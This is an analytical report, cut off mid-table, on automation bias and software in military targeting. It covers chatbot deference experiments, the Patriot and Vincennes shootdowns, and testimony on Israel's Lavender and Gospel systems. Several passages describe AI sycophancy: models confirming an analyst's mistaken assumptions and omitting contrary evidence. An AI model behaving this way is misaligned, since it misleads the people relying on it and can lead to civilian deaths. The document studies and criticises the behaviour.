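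The 80% figure probably overstates surrender, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that many people would have given anyway. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. The chatbot's correct answers raised accuracy by more than its wrong answers lowered it. On these figures, access would raise average accuracy if the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time and people used it in the same way. That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which would be wrong for a decision to strike a school.

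In the second experiment, with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure did not increase deference to the chatbot. Hurried participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those without a limit. Time pressure did lower accuracy in all conditions. Under pressure, regular users of the chatbot got 71% right when it was accurate but only 12% when it was wrong, compared with 47% for people working unaided with unlimited time.

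In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received a small payment and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Because they received the incentives and the feedback together, it is unclear which helped.

Some accounts overstate these findings. Participants did not know which answers the researchers had made faulty, yet Defense One reports that users rely on AI "even when they know it's wrong". In the summary by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but a set of puzzles is limited evidence for so broad a claim.

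### Warnings about military use and two remedies

*Digital Yes-Men*, by the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik (2025), is the most developed account of the military risk from sycophancy. It argues that sycophancy worsens users' existing biases in the short term and leads the organisation to trust the system too much in the long term. In one example, a model reports that a military objective is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. The analysis is theoretical and does not estimate how often this happens.

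*PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, raised a similar concern in June 2026, when it called sycophancy a "severe threat" (Liu, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). The article warned that models could validate choices commanders had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives, which could lead to miscalculation and collateral damage. The warning fits the newspaper's long-standing position that AI cannot replace commanders, though Lim doubts it can maintain that position (*China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, 2026). *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?* (Laperruque, 2026) extends the concern to police work.

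Kwik's first remedy is better design. Developers can train models on examples that challenge a user's mistaken assumption, and can penalise inaccurate agreement. The penalty requires ground truth, which is easy to supply for a mathematics problem but hard to supply for a compound whose use nobody has established. A badly tuned penalty could also produce a model that disputes correct assessments.

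The second remedy is to train officers to recognise sycophancy and avoid wording that triggers it. Kwik considers this training necessary because design can never completely remove sycophancy. But people often don't notice that their questions are one-sided. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people typed web search terms that reflected what they already believed and did not correct for it. The demands of a campaign can also shape what analysts ask. A former senior military official told Defense One that about two weeks into a conflict, as the prepared target list runs down, commanders start "demanding targets". That pressure makes an analyst more likely to ask why a building is a target than to ask what the building is.

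Kwik therefore also discusses ways to limit the damage when sycophancy occurs anyway. One common idea is to have the model argue against the analyst. The number experiment suggests that an unselected sample of the evidence might work better. Random sequences led twice as many people to the rule as contradictory ones did, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. For the compound, the analyst would see the model's summary alongside several reports drawn at random from the file.

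### From online puzzles to trained analysts

Trained analysts could well do better than these volunteers, because they know their subject, the stakes are high and they may have to cite sources and defend a judgement to colleagues. In the first Wharton experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

But some of the protection may not carry over to intelligence analysis, because participants in the third experiment learned at once whether each answer was right, while an analyst may never learn what a building was used for. Source-checking rules protect well against invented reports but poorly against missing ones, unless they also require a search for contrary evidence. Good reasoning is not enough either, because Batista and Griffiths' result applies even to a perfectly rational user who does not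 know how the model selected the evidence.

Sycophancy also makes a model less useful as a second opinion. The model may repeat an analyst's mistake in more confident prose, and a supervisor may then count the analyst and the model as independent sources.

A more direct test would give trained analysts case files with known answers and contrary reports planted in them. Testers would vary whether the analyst's instructions suggested an answer, then count how many planted reports appeared in the model's reply and how many in the analyst's final assessment. They would also need a comparison group using keyword search, because analysts without a language model miss reports too.

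## Accident investigations: the Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Much of the best public evidence on how trained crews use targeting software in combat comes from two older cases. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 US Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American military aircraft. Official investigators published much of their reasoning about both cases, but nothing comparable is public for the recent AI-assisted strikes in Gaza and Iran.

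Neither Patriot nor Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, used machine learning. People had written the rules for telling friends from enemies, so investigators could ask whether a rule was bad or whether a crew had ignored good information. In some modes, both systems could fire without a human order, but in the Tornado and Vincennes cases a person decided to fire.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

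In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a US Army Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They queried it with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. They received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

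Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

An IFF reply would still have prevented the classification. But the Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

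The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had done little to teach them to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18 and the base rate

In early April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By then the Army had added safety measures meant to put people firmly in control, according to Breaking Defense. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had identified one of the two aircraft it shot down as an anti-radiation missile and the other, which must be the F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is classified, and the public summary does not explain what made a fighter look like a ballistic missile. In a third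 incident, a US fighter pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

The board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Including the two engagements of allied aircraft, nine of 11 engagements (82%) were correct.

The low base rate of real targets helps explain how Patriot could do so well against missiles and still kill three allied aircrew. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, and Patriot shot down an aircraft on roughly one sortie in 20,000. That error rate would have been impressive if real targets had been common, but there were only nine, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. The Defense Science Board concluded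 that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

### Specification and deference in the Patriot case

Under the four-way test of failures, the broad criteria were a specification failure, because software that applied them perfectly would still have labelled the Tornado a missile. The dead transponder was a separate data failure, because the rule treated silence as a sign of an enemy when the cause was a broken power supply. The inquiry's findings suggest that fixing either problem could have saved the aircraft.

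The crew deferred to the system when they treated its label as sufficient reason to fire. It is hard to call this a personal lapse, because they had no independent information to check the label against, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. The military had more reason for doubt than the crew did. The encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Commanders could therefore have known that a missing reply was weak evidence, yet the Army still taught crews to trust software that relied on it. The crew showed automation bias, but much of it came from training and procedure.

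The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to divide up in this way because little about it is public. It does show that adding human control on paper was not enough. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) uses the ship's data tapes, radio recordings and testimony to reconstruct what followed.

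The ship's radar picked up the aircraft almost immediately, 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", because a standing order required that label for every track that began in Iran. The sailor responsible for identification checked a list of commercial flights. About three minutes into the flight, the same sailor reported a military transponder code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens.

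The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement. Rogers had told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles, but he held off when the aircraft reached that distance. Then a petty officer began reporting, eventually in shouts, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24, and two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

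### What Aegis displayed

In a common account of the Vincennes accident, Aegis recognised an airliner and the crew overruled it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that the system identified a civilian aircraft, citing a 2018 magazine article. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites them and treats the case as an example of algorithm aversion. An early version appeared in 1988 in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, which reported that leaked findings blamed the sailors and not the computers.

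The official investigation supports only part of this. Aegis measured the aircraft's movements correctly but did not identify it as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement of the findings that Aegis was "never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to make that judgement. Aegis did have a rule for automatically labelling tracks as enemies, but it applied only to aircraft flying at 1,150 knots or more.

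| | What the ship's system held | What the captain's team believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, past 12,000 feet in the last minute | Descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Increasing; one operator recalled 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, associated with F-14s |
| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor | Veering off into an attack profile |
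| Identity | "Unknown assumed enemy", then "F-14", both entered by operators | Iranian F-14 |

A crew member who selected the track on an individual console could read its altitude and transponder code, but the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. They also drew the air corridor as a single line, so an aircraft inside the corridor but three miles from its centre looked off course. A Mode III code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft used Mode III too.

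The military code probably came from a different aircraft. The identification operator read it on a separate unit, which kept querying the same distance until someone changed the setting by hand. If the operator left the setting on Bandar Abbas, the unit could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried signals unusually far. The investigators found this plausible but could not confirm it.

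The investigators could not satisfactorily explain the reports of a descent. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a stressed person who already expects an attack misperceives whatever doesn't fit. The timeline records another possible source of confusion. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 early in the flight, and a British warship's data link then gave 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. One operator called up the old number for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch. Nothing in the timeline shows that this produced the false reports, but anyone who called up 4474 in Aegis after the change would have seen accurate data for the friendly aircraft, not the airliner.

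The tapes also showed that the Pentagon's first public account was wrong. Crowe had said that the airliner was diving and outside its corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, investigators would have relied mainly on the crew's memories, and several crew members sincerely remembered a descent.

### A bad rule on the ship too

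Much like Patriot's broad missile criteria, the standing order to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy used a proxy for hostility, in this case the aircraft's origin. The US Department of Defense report lists ten civilian flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day, whereas F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there over the previous week. The order contained criteria for relabelling an aircraft as commercial, but censors redacted them from the public version.

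How much the label mattered is debatable. Crowe thought the F-14 error was not critical, because without it the track would have remained an assumed enemy and the crew would probably have acted the same way. He meant this as a defence of the crew, but it is also a strong criticism of the order. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, ordered a correction to the guidance. Crist also thought the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. If Crowe was right, accounts that blame the shootdown mainly on the false reports of a descent overstate their importance.

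### Whether doctrine and training explain the difference

Both crews had very little time. On the Vincennes, Rogers first heard of a possible threat about four minutes before firing, and had less than a minute once the aircraft was close. The Vincennes crew acted against correct altitude data on their consoles, while the Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification.

Kahn and colleagues attribute much of this contrast to differences between the two services, arguing that the Army biased its crews towards the system while the Navy biased its crews towards human judgement. Patriot and Aegis have similar automatic modes, but Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics said Patriot training relied on rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, and a 1991 training manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction.

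The Army half of the argument is well supported, since the British and American inquiries both found that crews had learned to trust the software. The Navy half is weaker, because the manual appeared three years after the shootdown. It cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned, and the Navy may have written it with the accident in mind. Its advice is also less sceptical than it first seems. The manual says that if time is short and no correct IFF reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Patriot's software applied much the same rule to the Tornado.

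Testimony from 1988 gives some support to the algorithm aversion explanation, because the captain and his main air-defence adviser both deferred to people. Rogers, the captain, did not usually read the console and relied on operators who were better trained on it. The adviser's console showed the aircraft climbing, but the adviser accepted colleagues' reports without checking and later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything". However, the crew also trusted the screen when it displayed the F-14 tag, which Crist called a "positive, authoritative identification". Algorithm aversion does not explain that trust, and Aegis had given no recommendation for the crew to reject.

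The frigate USS Sides tracked the same aircraft from about 18 miles away, and its operators saw it climbing. Two of them recalled identifying it as a commercial flight, and the captain judged it no threat, partly because an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. The comparison between the ships is rough, because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Stress and position may therefore explain more of the difference than training does.

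*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the design of military software also contributes to accidents, because operators can give input only late in development, when changes are expensive. For example, in 1991 a timing error that grew during long periods of operation stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

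Software can meet its technical requirements and still fail its users if nobody required it to make the important facts easy to see. This fits much of what happened on the Vincennes. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he also recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. During the engagement, one officer repeatedly pressed the wrong button while trying to assign a missile. Design does not explain everything, though, since better screens would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder or ended the gun battle.

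The two displays could also lead crews into different mistakes. Patriot showed its crew a conclusion to accept or doubt, while Aegis showed accurate measurements alongside a label that people had entered, and the crew had to notice that they conflicted. Training the Vincennes crew to trust the system more might have led them to believe the altitude reading, but it could equally have strengthened their belief in the F-14 tag.

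## Testimony from Gaza: Lavender, the Gospel and their reviewers

The best evidence outside the Israeli military about its targeting software in Gaza comes from officers and soldiers who spoke to journalists anonymously. Nobody outside the military has anything like the ship's data tapes that investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had.

### The witnesses

The first detailed accounts appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, which worked with its sister publication Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (November 2023) relied on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and *Lavender* (2024) on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. In December 2024 The Washington Post published an investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. The largest inquiry, The New York Times's *Israel loosened its rules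 to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, since describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Their testimony is fairly strong evidence that a practice existed, particularly when several officers described it to different newspapers, though the same person may have spoken to more than one. It is weak evidence of how common the practice was, because the people who agreed to talk are not a random sample of the army. It can also be unreliable about how the software works, since an officer who uses a score every day may know little about how engineers produced it. RUSI concluded that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military gives them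 access to its systems.

### Three systems

| System | Output | Reported inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) | Buildings, tunnels and other sites recommended for attack | Intercepted communications, satellite images, social networks |
| Lavender | A score for each person, estimating how likely they are to be a militant | Phone contacts, chat groups, changes of phone or address, captured or collected Hamas files |
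| Where's Daddy? | An alert when a listed person enters a particular place, often the family home | Phone location |

In practice the systems overlap. The Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that draws on hundreds of algorithms and that analysts can query. A former military leader said such software could search years of satellite images for tiny changes that might reveal a buried rocket launcher, doing in 30 minutes what would take people a week. Less is known about the Where's Daddy? tool. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the military uses a tool with its function but could not confirm any other technical details.

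Before the war, according to the Post, analysts had to confirm each recommended target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it before a strike.

NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes a military statement that the goal for the Gospel is a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Agreement with an analyst is a proxy for correct identification, which is what the military needs. The match rate rises if engineers improve the software, but also if analysts stop disagreeing with the software.

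### Learning from known militants

Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. It bases this on a 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence division, described software "for finding new terrorists". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) instead describes a model in which people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the software finds those who fit. Both accounts could be partly right, because Unit 8200's commander wrote in a book that people choose the features at first and the machine later finds others on its own.

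An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both classes, such as launchers and buses. In positive-unlabelled learning, developers have confirmed examples of only one class, in this case known militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, including both civilians and militants whom intelligence has not yet found. The software learns what distinguishes the known militants from the rest, then looks for unlabelled people who resemble them.

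Let *x* be a person's recorded data. Let *y* be 1 if the person really is a militant, and let *s* be 1 if the person is on the list of known ones. If the known militants are a random sample of all militants, and *c* is the share of militants who are known, then

p(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *c* × p(*y* = 1 | *x*).

The software can estimate from its data the probability that someone with a given record is on the list of known militants. To get the probability that the person is a militant, developers must divide by *c*, the share of all militants who are on the list, which requires knowing how many militants there are in total. Suppose the list has 1,000 militants, and people with a certain record have a 20% chance of being on it. If there are 2,000 militants in all, *c* is 0.5 and each of these people has a 40% chance of being a militant. If there are 4,000, the chance is 80%, and the records don't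 show which total is right.

The same gap makes accuracy hard to measure. Developers can hide 100 known militants from the software during training and count how many it finds, which gives an estimate of recall. But when the software flags an unlabelled person, it may have found a militant or made a mistake, and developers can't tell which from the training data.

The assumption of a random sample also looks doubtful. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and so did not know who they were. By contrast, the head of data science said in the 2023 presentation that such a tool had found commanders of Hamas missile squads during the May 2021 war. If the known militants were mostly people important enough to track, the software learned what those people's phone records looked like, and a foot soldier's records may look more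 like a neighbour's than a commander's.

Developers can check the method by investigating a random sample of the people it flags, so Human Rights Watch's claim that it relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" is too strong as a criticism of the method itself. According to +972's sources, the army did run such a check. The value of that check depends on how the analysts decided who was a militant.

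### Targets per day

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that there had been times when the military produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 in a day. This comparison exaggerates the software's effect. The phrase "there were times" suggests that 50 was a low figure, and Kochavi compared a year of slow work by analysts with the output of an 11-day war in 2021. The increase was probably still very large. A military official in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post that the army could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them.

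The pace of attack rose too. The military says it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. In 2021 it struck 1,500 in 11 days, about 135 a day.

The number of targets proposed each day served as a proxy for damage to Hamas as a fighting force. One person who worked in the military's targets division told +972 Magazine that its staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate" and had no time to examine each one in depth. Five officers told Kingsley that superiors encouraged many of those looking for targets to propose a certain number each day. Several elite units had more time to find a few important people, but most units, especially those in divisions preparing to invade, had to produce much longer lists quickly.

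Counting targets gives a rocket launcher and a junior Hamas member's home equal weight. One of +972's sources called low-ranking people "garbage targets" because killing them mattered so little to the fighting. The count also included "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings, which made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days of the war. Sources said attacks on these buildings were meant to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, but the air force's chief of staff said each attack had a legitimate military target.

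Officers disagreed about whether targets ever ran short. C. said that "the targets never end", while B. said that the army finished its targets very quickly and that superiors shouted for more. Both may be right, because the army could run out of names above a strict threshold but always find more by lowering it. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold can add many more wrong names than right ones, as the earlier invented example shows.

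Even a limit can become a goal. On 8 October 2023 the high command ordered that strikes endanger no more than 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described the order as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point whom the Times consulted, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. The command removed the limit two days later, so officers had little time to treat it as one.

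### Resemblance to a militant

Lavender scored people on their resemblance to known militants, as a stand-in for membership of an armed group. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone or address could reportedly raise a person's score.

How well these features identify militants depends on circumstances. In peacetime, someone who changes phone and address every few months may be hiding. After the bombing began, about 1.7 million people in Gaza fled their homes, and a source told +972 that people were changing phones "all the time", lending them to relatives or losing them. The same behaviour was then much weaker evidence that someone was a militant. This is an extremal failure in the terms of Goodhart's law, unless engineers adjusted the features for wartime. No source mentions whether they did.

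According to +972 Magazine, the software sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that an operative once owned. Calling patterns explain some of these errors, since a civil defence worker in a territory governed by Hamas has ordinary reasons to phone Hamas officials.

Other errors may have come from the labels. Someone who had worked with the data science team said that its members used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom this person did not consider militants. If, for example, 50 civil defence workers were labelled as militants in the training data, the software might learn to flag hundreds of other people who make similar phone calls.

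### Estimating who is in a house

The military used a person's phone as a proxy for the person, and an alert that the phone had arrived home as a proxy for the person's presence when the bomb fell. Both proxies could fail. B. said that the most common mistake arose when a target had given the phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". Another source described learning that a target was home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after the target had moved with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. Kingsley describes a similar case from November 2023, in which seven hours passed between the last check on a money changer and the strike. The strike killed two women, and the money changer survived.

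Phones also stood for everyone else in the building. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used signals from cell towers to estimate how many phones were still active in each. Officers then assumed that people had left a particular building at the same rate as they had left the sector:

estimated occupants = residents before the war × (current phone use / phone use before the war).

A house with ten registered residents counted as holding five if phone use had halved. Seventeen soldiers and officials described this model to the Times. +972 Magazine had reported much the same method eight months earlier, including results that were not whole numbers.

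Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* compares the model with the Allied estimate of German tank production in the Second World War. Mathematicians used the serial numbers of captured tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 tanks a month. Spies had reported 1,400, and the true figure was 245. Statistical estimates can therefore be more accurate than traditional intelligence. But the mathematicians were estimating a total, in which errors can cancel out, while an officer deciding on a strike needs the number for one house.

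The model could be accurate on average across a sector and still badly undercount the people in a particular house. Suppose that half of the homes in a sector are empty and the others still hold all ten of their residents. The formula gives five people per home, which is correct on average. But if officers strike when a phone shows that the target has just come home, they will mostly strike occupied homes, with ten people in each. The undercount also weakens any limit on civilian deaths. B. said that the limit for a junior target was five civilians at one point, and a house of ten that the model counted as five would have been within that limit.

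People also crowded together. Before the war, 16 members of the Malaka family lived in a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. On 16 November 2023, an Israeli strike aimed at a tunnel hit the house. Surviving relatives say that 52 people were inside and that at least 42 died. The surrounding neighbourhood was largely empty. If a quarter of its residents had remained, the formula would have estimated four people in the house. Because of a network outage hours earlier, tracing the registered residents' phones might have suggested that nobody was there.

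A soldier told the Post about a variant for a campaign against about 50 buildings. Software estimated the number of people in a district from its phones, divided that by the number thought to live there, and showed a green light if occupancy was 25% or less, which meant that the building could go to a commander for a decision. But a percentage is a poor proxy for the number of people present. A tower with 200 residents at 25% occupancy holds 50 people and gets a green light, while a house with four residents at 50% occupancy holds two and does not. A separate limit on civilian deaths could have caught this error if officers applied it with a better estimate.

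The soldier also complained that children have no phones. This matters little if analysts compare current phone use with phone use before the war, because people without phones are missing from both counts, provided that families leave together. If analysts instead convert the number of phones directly into a number of people, they will miss the children unless they correct for them. Dead batteries make both estimates too low.

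Officers could have discovered such errors by counting the dead after strikes, but eleven officers involved in target selection told the Times that the military seldom tried to count civilian deaths even when it reviewed completed strikes, which made it almost impossible to judge the model. +972's sources said that for junior targets the army skipped its usual post-strike checks to save time, and did not know whether the target himself had died. From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing disastrously inaccurate estimates.

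### 37,000 names and a 10% error rate

The most quoted number about Lavender is 37,000. McKernan and Davies (2024), in *The machine did it coldly*, the Guardian's report on the same testimony, say that the database identified 37,000 potential targets "at one stage". B. described this as a peak and said the number "changed all the time" with the definition of a Hamas operative. A broad definition added many police officers and civil defence staff to the list, so the 37,000 figure reflects a broad definition.

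The military denies that Lavender's list was ever a strike list. In the 2023 lecture that +972 obtained, the head of data science said that the unit ranks results and determines "the threshold". The magazine added in brackets that this was the threshold for attacking a target, but the officer's words could equally mean a threshold for closer investigation. Testimony about the war is stronger evidence that the list was used for strikes. Several of +972's sources said that a person on the list became a target once an officer had confirmed that the person was a man, subject to a check on collateral damage. Three officers told the Times that in some units, a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. In other units, officers confirmed a person only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The list therefore seems to have been a strike list in some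 units and a source of leads in others.

The sources also disagree about how long this lasted. +972 reports that the army approved wide use of the lists about two weeks into the war. One officer, E., said mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said tracking expanded to everyone on the list a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The number of people who died because of Lavender depends heavily on which account is right.

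The 10% error rate came from a test before that approval. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected and found that it had identified Hamas affiliation with 90% accuracy. Because the sample contained only selected people, the figure measures precision, not recall.

The analysts' definition of a correct result matters much more than sampling error, which for a sample of 300 is only about three or four points either side of 90%. The test reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also runs ministries and a police force. +972 makes a stronger claim, that the other 10% were known not to belong to the military wing. If a fifth of the affiliated people had held civilian posts, only 72% of the sample would have been fighters. The analysts may also have consulted the same intelligence files that were used to produce the scores, in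 which case they would have confirmed some of the software's mistakes.

No public data can narrow down how many people were killed because of a wrong identification. The number could be well above or below 3,700, which is 10% of the 37,000 people on the list. The army measured the 10% error rate at one threshold, but the list reached 37,000 at what was probably a looser one, where a larger share of names would be wrong. Many people on the list were never attacked, and the military's 15,000 targets in 35 days included tunnels, launchers and high-rises as well as homes. Some strikes missed the person they were aimed at, and some reviewers rejected names. The 3,700 also excludes relatives and neighbours, who by several sources' accounts made up most of the dead in such strikes.

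### Twenty seconds

The 20-second figure also came from B., who described spending that long on each target and handling dozens a day. In that time B. checked whether the person was a man, usually by listening to the person's voice, because the army assumed that Hamas's military wing had no women. Assessing collateral damage was a separate step, so the 20 seconds covered only confirming identity, not the whole decision to bomb.

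Kahn and co-authors think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. The Post's account partly supports them, reporting that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. But another person told the Post that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which matches what B. described. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the division responsible for Gaza sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Some units probably did check targets in seconds early in the war, but this was probably not the norm across the army.

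Lack of time does not fully explain a 20-second check, since 90 names would take only half an hour at that rate. B. said that staff had checked more carefully at first, found that the software was usually right, and then settled on the single question. Another officer said that it made no sense to spend an analyst's time on a junior militant. An officer who follows such a protocol may not be showing automation bias in the psychological sense, because the institution has already decided to defer to the software.

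The check caught women whom the software had selected by mistake, but it could not catch a man who had borrowed a militant's phone. The army could still have recorded the share of women on each list and used it to estimate the total error rate. If wrongly linked phones were equally likely to belong to men and women, a list on which 5% of the names turned out to be women's would contain about 10% errors. Tracking that share would also have been an easy way to notice a rise in errors after someone lowered the threshold.

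B. also defended the system, expressing "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort an analyst's judgement, and a score at least treats everyone with the same record alike. That is a good reason to use a score as one check, but it doesn't justify removing the other checks.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was not a system but "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack, and that the IDF did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. According to the IDF, analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition, and commanders had to assess military advantage and expected civilian harm case by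 case. The IDF rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The Israeli military says that more information makes targeting more accurate. It told the Post that these tools had, "if anything", minimised collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. It told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

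Parts of the IDF's account agree with the testimony. Sixteen soldiers and officials described Lavender to the Times as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. The IDF could also have a directive requiring independent checks even if some units ignore it. Its denial of prediction is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which a serving officer described software that rates people by their similarity to known militants. The officer was discussing a tool first used in 2021, so the IDF could be right if Lavender is a different tool. But three people told the Post that Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to belong to a militant group.

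The military's intelligence branch was divided over quality years before the war. An internal audit found that some Arabic-language software failed to understand important slang. Hamas operatives used *batikh* (watermelon) to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell the two meanings apart. Two people told the Post that an audit of one language tool had found it less accurate than a human officer. These audits covered language software, not Lavender, but errors in reading messages could affect any system that relied on those messages.

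Critics also objected that daily reports to commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so a senior officer who distrusted the software could not discount its findings. Unit 8200 also cut its Arabic specialists, and by October 2023 engineering and technology staff made up 60% of the unit, twice the share of a decade earlier. Some former commanders partly blamed this shift for Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack. They may have had professional reasons to dislike the reorganisation, but having fewer Arabic speakers would also make it harder to catch the errors that the audits found.

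Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who thinks Western militaries must adopt AI, called it a "game-changer" for pace but doubted it was one for quality. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argued that finding enemy capabilities faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. That could be true of rocket launchers, but it is less convincing for junior members whom the army's own officers considered unimportant.

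### Misspecification or policy

The four-way test from the warehouse example gives different answers for different parts of the process.

| Reported practice | Most likely category | What would change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data label civil defence workers as Hamas operatives | Wrong objective | Proof that commanders meant to target them |
| A militant's old phone leads officers to its new owner | Stale or false data | Proof that the records were current and the software misread them |
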